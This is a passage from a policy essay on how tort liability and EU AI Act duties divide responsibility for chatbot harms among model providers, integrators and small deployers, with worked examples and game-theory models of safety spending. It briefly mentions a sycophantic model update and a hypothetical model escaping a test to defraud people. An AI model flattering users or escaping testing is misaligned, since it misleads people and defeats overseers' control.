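Courts could keep the AI's share of fault from being lost by treating the AI as a company's employee, because an employer takes on its employee's whole share. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the employer's 64% total exceeded the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. But it isn't obvious which company would count as an AI's employer. On Schneier's view it would be the deployer, so in the travel case the AI's share would fall on the five-person agency rather than the company that trained the model.

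### The proposal for joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception to several liability. If two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, and together cause a harm that cannot be divided, each should be jointly and severally liable. Nevada and Oregon, which mostly use several liability for negligence, already make an exception for certain spills of hazardous substances. The EU's new product liability directive also lets an injured person claim the full amount from any of the liable companies.

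In the worked example, the exception would raise the author's compensation from $30,000 to $75,000, but it wouldn't restore the $15,000 the author lost when their share of the fault rose from 10% to 25%. It also wouldn't address leakage that went only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 answers by the absolute measure.

Jurors who know the rule might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The third phase of the experiment tested this kind of behaviour with four rules that each had a sharp threshold. Of the 258 answers from jurors who had learned one of these rules, only 10 moved across its threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had learned rules without one. None of the jurors who crossed a threshold gave the money as their reason. One reduced the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, but gave almost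 the same explanation as before.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to abuse the exception. The evidence for this is fairly weak. For joint and several liability, the estimated effect was 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5. Pooling all four rules showed a small but statistically significant shift in the victim's favour. They also cite an observational study by Best and Donohue, in which real juries were less likely to put more than half of the fault on a victim when that would have ended the claim.

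A more serious objection is that a company with very little fault may have to pay everyone else's share of the damages. *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, by the law firm Kennedys, gives the usual justification for this, which is that leaving an innocent person unpaid is more unfair than burdening a company that was slightly at fault and can afford it.

That argument is easier to accept when the company that can afford to pay is a large model provider than when it is the travel agency. Suppose the agency is 5% at fault for a traveller's $100,000 injury, the bankrupt software firm is 60% at fault, and the model provider is 35% at fault. If the traveller collects everything from the agency, the agency can seek contribution from the provider. In a state where contribution stops at each company's own share, the agency gets back at most $35,000 and loses at least $65,000. If the state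 instead splits the bankrupt firm's share between the agency and the provider in proportion to their fault, the agency loses only $12,500. A rule like that would make the proposal much fairer to small companies.

The agency may be better placed than the software firm to seek contribution from the model provider. Unless the software firm passed on the provider's terms, the agency never agreed to them, so the provider's $6,000 cap might not limit the agency's claim.

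Opponents of joint liability also argue that it can drive suppliers away. In testimony to the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2011), one opponent pointed to companies that supplied materials for medical devices. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect them so that patients could still get the devices. A model provider that earns a few dollars from a small medical product might similarly decide not to sell to its maker. But courts were not finding the materials suppliers liable, so their problem was presumably the cost of being sued, which several liability would not have removed.

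Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the exception could be costly for small and medium-sized AI companies, but think stronger incentives to prevent harm would justify the cost. The exception covers parties that "deployed or used" generative AI, however, and a model provider that only sells access to its model could argue that it did neither. If that argument succeeded, the agency and the software firm would be liable for each other's shares, while the provider would be exempt from the rule.

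### Proving which company was at fault

Dividing fault also requires evidence of what each company did wrong, and swap tests alone can't determine each company's percentage. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, says it is hard to prove how much each company contributed when one supplies the data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. Hilbert separates this from the difficulty of proving that any particular decision inside a very large model caused a particular answer, especially for an injured person with no access to the company's systems.

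Hilbert would grade each company's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. The company that trained the model would be responsible for the model's general tendencies, such as inventing facts, and the company that deployed it would be responsible for the setting and the safeguards. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but two juries using it could still assign very different percentages of fault in the case of the travel agency's chatbot.

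Hilbert says that joint and several liability applies when the contributions to the harm can't be separated. That is true in some states but not in Colorado, as the pollution case shows. A Colorado jury would still have to assign percentages, and the injured person would lose any share of the damages assigned to a bankrupt company.

Hilbert suggests shifting the burden of proof to companies. If an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, a court could presume that the system was defective unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. To divide fault between companies, he points to the American law on cleaning up toxic waste sites, under which each polluter has to prove how small its own share is. A model provider could attempt this with its test results and training records, but the travel agency would find it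 much harder because it has little more than its chat logs and its contract with the software firm.

A common fund would avoid the need to divide fault. The United States taxes every dose of certain vaccines and uses the money to compensate people who may have been injured by them. About 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay the traveller even if the software firm were bankrupt and nobody could identify the model. However, careful companies would pay for careless ones unless each company's charge depended on its record, and someone would still have to decide which injuries the AI had probably caused.

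## How liability and regulation change each firm's spending on safety

Liability should cover the traveller's hospital bill and also give companies a reason to prevent the next allergic reaction. A rule that gets the traveller paid can still give that incentive to a company that could have done little to prevent the injury.

### The least-cost avoider and the judgment-proof firm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider.

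In the case of the chatbot that wrongly describes a meal as free of nuts, the software firm could make its program copy the hotel's list of ingredients word for word, for perhaps $4,000 a year. The model provider might need $10 million a year of extra training and testing to stop the model inventing ingredients. For this one product, the software firm is the least-cost avoider. But if 5,000 software firms had the same problem, their fixes would cost $20 million a year in total, and the provider would be the least-cost avoider.

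Holding the wrong company liable would matter less if the companies could bargain easily, because the liable company could pay the other to take the precaution. A firm that spends $6,000 a year on a model cannot arrange that with its provider.

The least-cost avoider may also be judgment-proof. Such a company takes too little care because it cannot lose more than it owns, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1986. Suppose the software firm has assets of $50,000, and its chatbot has a 10% chance each year of causing a $100,000 injury. Copying the ingredients would cut the chance to 5%. That prevents $5,000 of harm a year on average for $4,000, so the firm ought to do it. Whether it will depends on the rule and on its assets:

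| Rule and assets | Firm's average yearly cost without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, firm can pay in full | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Strict liability, firm has $50,000 | $5,000 | $6,500 |
| Negligence, firm has $50,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |

Under strict liability, the poorer firm saves money by skipping the check. Negligence works better here because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so running the check saves the firm money, assuming a court would treat skipping it as careless. If the firm had less than $40,000, it would save money by skipping the check under negligence too.

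Both ideas are harder to apply when two companies can each reduce the risk. Calabresi's test makes one of them liable, but the cheapest solution may be for the provider to make invented ingredients rarer and for the software firm to catch the rest. If only the software firm has to pay for injuries, the provider has little reason to do its part. Moving all the liability to the provider, which can certainly pay, removes the software firm's reason to add a cheap check. A negligence rule can in principle give both a reason to act, since each company pays if it skips its own precaution, but a court then has to work out what each should have done.

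Each company's best choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. If a provider knows that its customers must check every answer, it can spend less on training.

### A safety rule that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. Their game has a model provider and a "domain specialist", which corresponds to our integrator. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero:

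1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the provider, the integrator, both or neither.
2. The two firms agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The provider builds a model with safety b₀.
4. The integrator turns it into a product with safety b₁, which can't be lower than b₀.

Either firm can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise their profits are:

Provider: d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

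Integrator: (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, d is the provider's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each firm. Because cost rises with the square of the improvement, each further improvement costs more than the last.

In our own calculation, which is not from the paper, we set r to 4, both cost terms to 1, and the provider's share to one half. Each firm then earns 2 for every unit of final safety. The integrator keeps improving the product until the next bit of safety costs as much as it earns, which happens after one unit, however much safety the provider has delivered. The provider also stops after one unit, so final safety is 2 and each firm earns 3 after costs.

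Now the regulator sets a floor of 1.6 for the integrator alone. Although the product already exceeds this floor, the rule lowers its safety from 2 to 1.6, because the provider can now invest nothing and rely on the law to make the integrator reach 1.6. The provider gives up some revenue but saves all its costs, so its profit rises from 3 to 3.2. The integrator would have stopped at 1 but now has to reach 1.6 by itself. That leaves it with 0.64, which it still prefers to walking away with nothing.

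| Floor for provider | Floor for integrator | Final safety | Provider earns | Integrator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| None | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Floors below 1.5 change nothing in this example, because the provider would lose too much revenue by withdrawing. Floors between 1.5 and 2 lower safety. A floor of 2 or more can't lower safety and can raise it, even if it applies only to the integrator. In that case, though, the provider does just enough work to keep the integrator from leaving and takes all the profit.

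Floors backfire above a threshold that falls as the provider's share of the revenue grows. The threshold is 1.75 if the provider gets a quarter of the revenue and about 1.26 if it gets three-quarters.

Legal minimums on both firms' safety levels raise safety and both firms' profits. The firms don't reach these levels on their own because each pays the whole cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it. Both would gain if both did more, but once the provider has done its part, the integrator earns more by breaking the deal. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and describe regulation as a commitment device. They suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

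They prove that with costs of this form, some floor on the integrator alone will backfire whenever both firms get part of the revenue. They also prove that both firms gain if the regulator sets floors slightly above what each firm already does, raising the integrator's floor by twice as much as the provider's. Both proofs hold the revenue split fixed, as our example does. They then simulated almost 50,000 games in which the firms bargained over the split and could invest in performance as well as safety. They found backfiring under each of the three bargaining rules they tried, when the integrator's floor was just below the level of safety without regulation.

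None of this is evidence that an actual law has backfired. In the travel case, the provider earns $6,000 a year from the software firm, so it would hardly change its training because of a rule for travel chatbots. The concern is greater for a rule that covers most of a provider's customers.

### Competing firms and the provider's share

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring. In Tsoy's game, one provider sells to two or more competing firms. The running example is travel agencies with a chatbot that might give bad advice about cancelling a booking.

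The provider spends money on safety training, negotiates a fee with each firm, and lets each firm add safety training of its own. Then the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation, while the provider pays nothing for them directly. A firm's cost per unit of output is:

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

The firm's own safety data is k and the provider's is n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, makes the provider's data count for less because it is less relevant to the firm's work. A higher β means accidents fall faster as data grows, and b sets how much those avoidable accidents cost. The term a covers ordinary production and any accidents that training cannot remove.

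Since each additional unit of safety data helps less than the last, each firm sets a target for the total, including the provider's contribution, and buys only what is missing. Suppose the target is 100. If the provider's training is worth 30, the firm adds 70, and if the provider cuts back to 10, the firm adds 90. A legal minimum of 80 for the total has no effect because the firm would reach 100 anyway. A minimum of 120 makes the firm add more, and the provider does at least as much as before.

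In the other game, the integrator adds one unit of safety however good or bad the model is, so the product gets worse when the provider withdraws. Tsoy attributes the backfiring to the fact that this game uses squared costs and doesn't model competition and bargaining directly. The costs look like the main reason, since even a firm with no competitors would have a target.

Which game is more realistic therefore depends on what integrators do when their model gets worse. A large company that measures its error rate may keep working until the rate is acceptable, as Tsoy assumes. Our software firm has few testers and little data, and would probably add the same few checks whether or not the model got worse. Neither paper tests its game against what real companies spend.

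The provider in Tsoy's model can still spend too little on safety, because it benefits from safety only through its fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what its customers save. Suppose an improvement costs the provider $60,000 and saves 50 firms $2,000 each, or $100,000 in total. If the provider can recover only 40% of that, it loses $20,000 and doesn't make the improvement. The firms would be willing to pay for it together, but each negotiates alone. With 100 customers, the provider would recover $80,000 and go ahead. Tsoy suggests that a government subsidy to the provider, funded by a tax on the companies in the market, might help.

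How the provider charges also affects its spending on safety. A fee per token makes each extra sale more expensive for the firm using the model, so the firm sells less and the provider recovers less of the value of its safety work. Tsoy finds that providers earn more and invest more in safety when they charge by subscription, but most API customers pay per token.

Competition among downstream firms has mixed effects on their safety spending. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But having more rivals also leaves each firm with less profit to protect, which lowers the level of safety it aims for. If firms use an open-weight model, they must do all the additional safety work themselves, and total investment in safety is generally lower.

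### When the provider passes its liability on

An appendix to Tsoy's paper covers the case where the provider also becomes liable for accidents. If the law only moves some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, safety spending and profits stay the same, because the provider raises its fees by the amount it expects to pay.

For example, suppose the software firm expects to pay $3,000 a year in damages, and a new law moves $2,000 of that to the provider. The provider raises its yearly fee from $6,000 to $8,000, so the firm saves $2,000 in damages but pays $2,000 more for the model. The firm has no new reason to change anything. The provider doesn't either, because its fees already depended on how many accidents the firm expected.

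New liability, for harm that nobody paid for before, has two opposite effects. It makes avoidable accidents more expensive, which encourages safety spending. It also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages it. In Tsoy's formulas, each firm's target for safety data rises and falls with the product of two numbers, the profit margin and the avoidable accident cost. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.02, so the product is 0.01:

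- New liability that adds 0.01 to the avoidable cost and 0.01 to the unavoidable cost gives 0.49 × 0.03 = 0.0147, so the target rises.
- New liability that adds 0.001 to the avoidable cost and 0.1 to the unavoidable cost gives 0.4 × 0.021 = 0.0084, so the target falls.

Making providers pay for harm they can't prevent may therefore reduce safety spending.

The result about passing on costs depends on assumptions that would rarely hold for small customers. All the firms in the game are alike, so the same fee suits everyone. A real provider that charges travel firms and publishers of children's stories the same price per token can't match the fee to each customer's risk. Tsoy also assumes that each firm's safety spending is part of its deal with the provider, but small customers usually accept standard terms.

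The game's most important assumption is that every company can pay what it owes. The software firm with $50,000 in assets could pay only half of a $100,000 injury, so moving that liability to the provider adds liability for the other half. If the provider could set a separate price for this firm and require the ingredient check, it would add its expected damages of $5,000 a year to the firm's fee. With $4,000 for the check, the firm would pay $9,000 a year, compared with the $5,000 it expected to pay when it skipped the check. Injuries would happen half as often and victims would be paid in full, but some small firms might not be able to afford the extra $4,000.

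### Harm to people outside the market

The two games account for victims very differently than a court would. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, safety matters because it increases revenue. The game has no term for people the product injures, so "everyone" in their finding that regulation can leave everyone better off means only the two firms.

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Why safety pays | It brings in more revenue | It reduces the cost of accidents |
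| Integrator's response to a less safe model | Adds the same amount of safety | Makes up the whole difference, up to its target |
| Harm to outsiders | Left out | Left out of the main game; an extension adds harm to consumers |
| Companies that can't pay damages | Left out | Left out |
| Weak floor on integrators alone | Can lower safety | Changes nothing |

In our earlier example, the two firms would choose a safety level of 4 if they could make a binding agreement, because that level maximises their joint profit. Suppose each unit of safety also spares outsiders losses worth 2. The best level for everyone together is then 6, but the firms would still choose 4. Better cooperation between the firms would not close that gap, so liability or regulation would have to.

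In Tsoy's extension, the firms' fines don't cover all the harm to consumers, but this doesn't always justify more safety spending. A safer model lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more, and every sale brings some risk that training can't remove. If that remaining risk is large, fewer sales may be better. This is a reasonable point about a dangerous product, but it seems less relevant to a travel chatbot, because a simple check would catch its worst errors.

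Neither game includes an organisation like Hugging Face, which bought nothing and was attacked anyway.

### Strict liability for developers

Several legal scholars want AI developers to pay for more of this harm to outsiders. Gabriel Weil, for example, supports strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. Strict liability would make the model provider pay even for errors that remain after every reasonable precaution, so it would have to consider whether each risky use was worth offering.

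Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects that strict liability would make a developer pay for all the harm its model does, while the developer earns only a fraction of the value of the good. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer earns the developer a cent and does $3 worth of good, mostly for people who would never pay for it. Each also has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a $1 million injury, or $1 of harm on average. The answers do more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer would lose an average of 99 cents on each and would train its model to refuse. Under negligence, it would owe nothing as long as answering was reasonable.

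Weil responds by proposing subsidies for the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's decision about any particular answer. Even if the government gave the developer $100 million a year, the developer would still save a dollar every time its model refused to answer. A subsidy for each useful answer could fix this, but someone would have to decide which answers deserved it.

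This is a strong objection to making developers pay for every harm their models contribute to, especially through deliberate misuse, but it is much weaker for the failures that matter most in the travel case. Ramakrishnan accepts that it may be plausible to hold a developer liable without proof of fault when a health chatbot clearly malfunctions, for example by making up plainly inaccurate information. An invented list of ingredients seems similar, and the public would lose nothing if the model refused to invent one.

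Mistakes by others in the chain are a harder case. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. The model then misdiagnoses a patient. If the developer had to pay, it might stop supplying universities. It would also have trouble buying insurance, because nobody can list all the ways customers might adapt a general-purpose model. Courts have raised similar doubts about insurance when refusing to hold makers of sound components liable for other companies' defective products.

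Some supporters of strict liability would limit it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid by itself presumably does, but one that finds weaknesses in simple code is harder to classify. The narrower rule would also not help someone who relied on a chatbot's wrong answer about food or refunds.

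Strict liability for developers would give a small integrator's injured customers a defendant that can pay. It would also probably raise the fees the integrator pays, and developers might refuse to serve small firms in risky fields such as medicine, where one injury could cost far more than the firm pays in fees. The rule would be least effective against small developers, because a company that can't pay its damages may take less care under strict liability than under negligence, as in the example of the $50,000 firm.

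### Negligence with regulation in advance

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule for developers and change it in two ways.

If a developer's carelessness causes its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone under current negligence law, because the loss is purely financial. To cover losses other than physical injury, Ramakrishnan would have courts recognise a duty to prevent AI agents from doing things that would be serious wrongs if a person did them. Courts could also protect people's clear expectations about how safely a model should behave.

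This might help the traveller who lost $1,600. A chatbot that misstates the refund terms is not much like a fraudster, so the traveller would probably have to rely on the broader version about expectations.

The other change would make carelessness easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer had been careless. The developer could still try to persuade the jury otherwise with evidence of how it trained and tested the model. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. An injured person could then spend much less on investigating how the developer trained its model, and might get a better settlement as a result.

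Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan doesn't think lawsuits are enough, because they discourage developers from looking for problems. A company that tests how often its model invents ingredients creates a record that an injured person's lawyer can use in court, and it can avoid creating that record by not testing. Yet society depends heavily on these companies to discover what their models can do. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the government or neutral outside experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

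The most serious objection to negligence liability is that careful companies pay nothing for the harm that remains. Suppose reasonable precautions cut a provider's wrong answers about food from 1,000 a year to 100, and one of the remaining 100 puts a traveller in hospital. The provider has met its legal duty, so the traveller, an insurer or another company in the chain, such as a travel agency, has to pay. If the agency reimburses its customer, it has no claim against a provider that wasn't careless. Strict liability would put this loss on the provider, which could spread it across millions of users.

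Regulation in advance raises different problems. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that government agencies tend to adopt technology slowly and may not get the money they need. He also points out that a rule for models above a fixed capability level would cover more companies as the technology spread, including small ones that might be unable to comply. He would instead regulate the leading companies as organisations, which would also cover models they use only internally.

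How regulation affects small firms depends largely on whom the regulator inspects. Ramakrishnan's regulation is aimed at the developers of the most advanced models, so our software firm would not need to hire a compliance team, and it might benefit from better information about its model. But it would still be liable for its own carelessness and would have to show what precautions it had taken.

### Liability protection for certified developers

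Ball proposes protection from lawsuits as a reward for AI developers that meet safety standards. A government commission would license private organisations to write the standards and audit developers, normally once a year. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that passed would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models, but would lose that protection if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

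Ball's first argument for this is that injured people tend to sue the company with the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus and it harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target for a lawsuit, however small its part in the harm. He compares AI to the telephone network, where a fraud victim can't sue the phone company for carrying the call. He also considers lawsuits a wasteful way to compensate people, because victims receive only about half of the money awarded, while the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85%.

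The proposal includes a safeguard against lenient auditors. If the commission found that a private auditor had been negligent, it could revoke the auditor's licence, and every developer that auditor had certified would lose protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid auditors known for passing everyone.

If most large developers had the same auditor, a commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because one company's failure would then expose all of them to lawsuits. Ball himself calls the mechanism a blunt instrument. The auditors would also compete for business from the developers they inspect, which would put some pressure on them to be lenient.

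Another objection is that protecting the developer may leave victims with nobody to sue who can pay, because a scammer who misuses a model has often disappeared or spent the money. Ball's proposal has no fund to compensate these victims, unlike the vaccine programme he praises.

Certification would not protect a developer from claims over failures in ordinary use, so it would not directly affect the travel case. Ball says developers should generally remain liable if a model escapes from a test and defrauds people. But with this protection in place, a great deal of money would depend on how misuse is defined. OpenAI has already called Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT "misuse", and a certified company would have even more reason to make that argument. Ball also mentions an alternative in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, whatever the claim.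 That version would cover failures in ordinary use and would have nearly the opposite effect to Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

A small integrator could be worse off under the main proposal. Suppose someone tricks the software firm's chatbot into producing fake booking confirmations, sells them to travellers for $100,000 and vanishes. The travellers can't sue the certified model provider, so their lawyers will consider suing the software firm and the agency. The software firm could seek certification itself, and Ball imagines specialised organisations for start-ups that build agents on heavily modified models. But an audit costing $50,000 a year, a trivial sum for OpenAI, would use up everything the software firm owns.

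## Whether the least capable actors are left as the final safety layer

In the travel case, nobody checked the chatbot's answer before the traveller cancelled the holiday. The model provider had released a model that sometimes invents terms. The software firm's program did not compare answers with the booking terms, and the agency's five employees were not reading the chats. The traveller was the final safety layer, the last actor who could catch the failure before it caused harm. But people ask a chatbot about cancellation terms because they don't know them, so the traveller could not easily notice a wrong answer.

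The same thing may happen all along the AI value chain. The argument goes like this:

1. Model providers release models that still have faults.
2. The duty to catch those faults falls largely on deployers and users.
3. Deployers and users often lack the information, access, staff or money to catch them.
4. So the last check before harm is also the weakest one.

Few people would dispute that models still have faults when they are released. Providers tell customers in their terms to check the output, and OpenAI's sycophantic update did well on the standard tests before launch. More testing would find more faults, but not all of them. A provider needs about 30,000 test conversations of the right kind to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and customers use a foundation model for thousands of purposes. The claims about duties and abilities are much more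 open to dispute.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is a good test of the claim about duties because it gives separate duties to model providers, integrators and deployers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a model provider must give documentation to companies that intend to build its model into an AI system, and keep it up to date. The documentation must enable them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the provider may withhold trade secrets. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the contents as the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it and information about its training data. The list does not include error rates. The provider puts the results of its own evaluations in a separate file, which Article 53 requires it to show only to regulators, on request.

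Suppose the provider knows that its model misstates a customer's terms once in 10,000 conversations. A warning that "outputs may be inaccurate" might satisfy a lenient regulator, but it would not help the software firm decide whether a check is worth $4,000 a year. The agency is not entitled even to that warning, because Article 53 protects companies that build AI systems and the agency only uses one.

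Article 53 also doesn't require the model to be accurate. Its duties concern documentation, copyright, a public summary of the training data and cooperation with regulators, although Teichmann describes it as requiring risk mitigation before release. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as serious threats to public health or security, but these don't include a wrong answer about a refund. If a model is free, open-source and below the systemic-risk level, its provider does not have to give integrators any documentation.

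Integrators can now report a model provider that breaks these rules through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and the Commission has been able to fine such providers since 2 August 2026. This could help a firm that is too small to negotiate. However, the firm has to sign the complaint and give reasons, so it must first realise that the documentation left something out. A fine would also not reimburse the firm for its losses.

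The Act demands much more when a system is high-risk, such as a tool that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties:

- It must follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
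- If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and tell the supplier and the regulator.
- It must report a serious incident immediately, to the system's provider first.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a five-person agency using a high-risk system would have the same duty to find a competent overseer as a bank with 50,000 employees. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lets small firms file simpler technical documentation and gives them other relief. But that relief mostly helps companies that build high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 26.

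Article 26 does not apply to the travel chatbot, because the chatbot is not high-risk. The agency must still support its employees' "AI literacy", but the Omnibus weakened this duty too. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff reach a sufficient level, because lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty burdened smaller companies in particular. The change saves the agency some money but makes it slightly less likely that anyone there knows how a chatbot fails.

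So no company had a duty under the Act to catch the answer that cost the traveller $1,600. In a case like this, the duty to check comes from the provider's contract terms and from negligence law, under which Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake.

### What suppliers must share, and when

The Omnibus also rewrote part of Article 25. If the agency became the provider of a high-risk system by ranking job applicants with a chatbot, the chatbot's original supplier would have to tell the agency about known limitations and failure modes, give it technical documentation, and allow it targeted access for testing. This is close to what a small firm needs to do a provider's job properly.

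The exception is very large, though. A supplier owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Any supplier can put this in its terms of use, and a careful lawyer would advise it to. The agency would then have to meet the provider's duties without knowing what the supplier knows about the system.

The Omnibus also added fines for suppliers that don't cooperate, but these rules don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started.

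| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers' documentation for integrators (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Suppliers' help and deployers' oversight for uses such as hiring and credit (Articles 25 and 26) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

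Model providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with Article 53.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The delay means a small deployer doesn't have to appoint an overseer until December 2027, but its suppliers also don't have to tell it about failure modes until then.

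Some systems will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. If a screening tool is on the market before December 2027, the rules apply to its provider and deployers only once its design changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It isn't obvious whether replacing the model behind a tool would count as a significant change, even though the model might matter more to applicants than anything else about the product.

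### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

A firm that fine-tunes a model seldom becomes a model provider under the EU AI Act. The European Commission treats it as one only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even then, the firm has to document only its own changes.

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is 33 times the amount the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. If the software firm fine-tuned a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of travel chats, it would use about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The firm would need to use more than 500,000 times as many to become a provider.

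This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. Williams and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that a short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would add an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. They would also treat a firm that substantially modifies a model as its manufacturer under the EU's product liability rules. Small firms would get simpler compliance options but no relief from liability.

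Their test would catch risky changes that the Commission's threshold misses, but the software firm would have to judge the consequences of changing a model it cannot inspect. At present, if the product is not high-risk, the Act leaves a gap in testing. The original provider tested a different version of the model, and the software firm has no duty under Article 53 to test the fine-tuned one.

### Who can see a rare fault

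A company cannot catch a fault that never appears in front of it. If a fault occurs independently in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that a company with *n* conversations never has a single case is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a deployer with 5,000 conversations a month has a 61% chance of having no such fault in a given month (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). The table also includes a smaller deployer, the size of our agency, and a software firm that serves 50 such agencies.

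| Company | Conversations a month | Expected cases | Chance of no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small agency | 500 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Larger deployer | 5,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Software firm with 50 small agencies | 25,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Model provider | 100 million | 10,000 | Practically zero |

Even these figures overstate deployers' ability to detect the fault, because cases can go unnoticed. If the larger deployer's staff read 100 of its 5,000 monthly chats, they will come across the fault about once every eight years.

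The model provider, by contrast, has 10,000 cases but may not recognise any of them. "Cancellation is free until 48 hours before departure" is true at some travel agencies, and the provider doesn't know which. Across 100 million conversations, an automated monitor that flagged 90% of the wrong answers and 1% of the good ones would flag 9,000 wrong answers and about a million good ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. An employee of the agency, who knows the terms, could recognise the wrong answer in seconds.

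Providers also can't see every conversation. Some business customers arrange for the provider not to keep their data, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends the provider no data.

The calculation also assumes that the fault is spread evenly, which is often untrue. A model might get only one kind of question wrong, such as questions about package holidays within two weeks of departure. If 100 of the larger deployer's 5,000 chats concern that kind of question and the model gets a tenth of them wrong, the deployer has ten failures a month and is much more likely to notice the problem than the average rate suggests.

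Combining the deployers' knowledge with the provider's scale would work better than relying on either alone. Suppose the provider's 100 million conversations come from 20,000 deployers with 5,000 each. In any month, about 7,900 deployers will have at least one case of the fault. If only 1% of those notice and report it, the provider gets 79 reports, each from someone who knows the right answer. Brown argued in 2023 that companies need a way to pass problems back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them. The AI Act creates such a channel for high-risk systems by requiring deployers to report serious incidents, but a travel agency would not have to report a misquoted refund policy to anyone.

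Agents make it harder for downstream companies to know what they are buying. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. The first attempt lost money. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially with newer models and better oversight tools. But at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic had tested the system in its own offices for months and still could not predict how it would behave in another company's.

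### What small firms can afford

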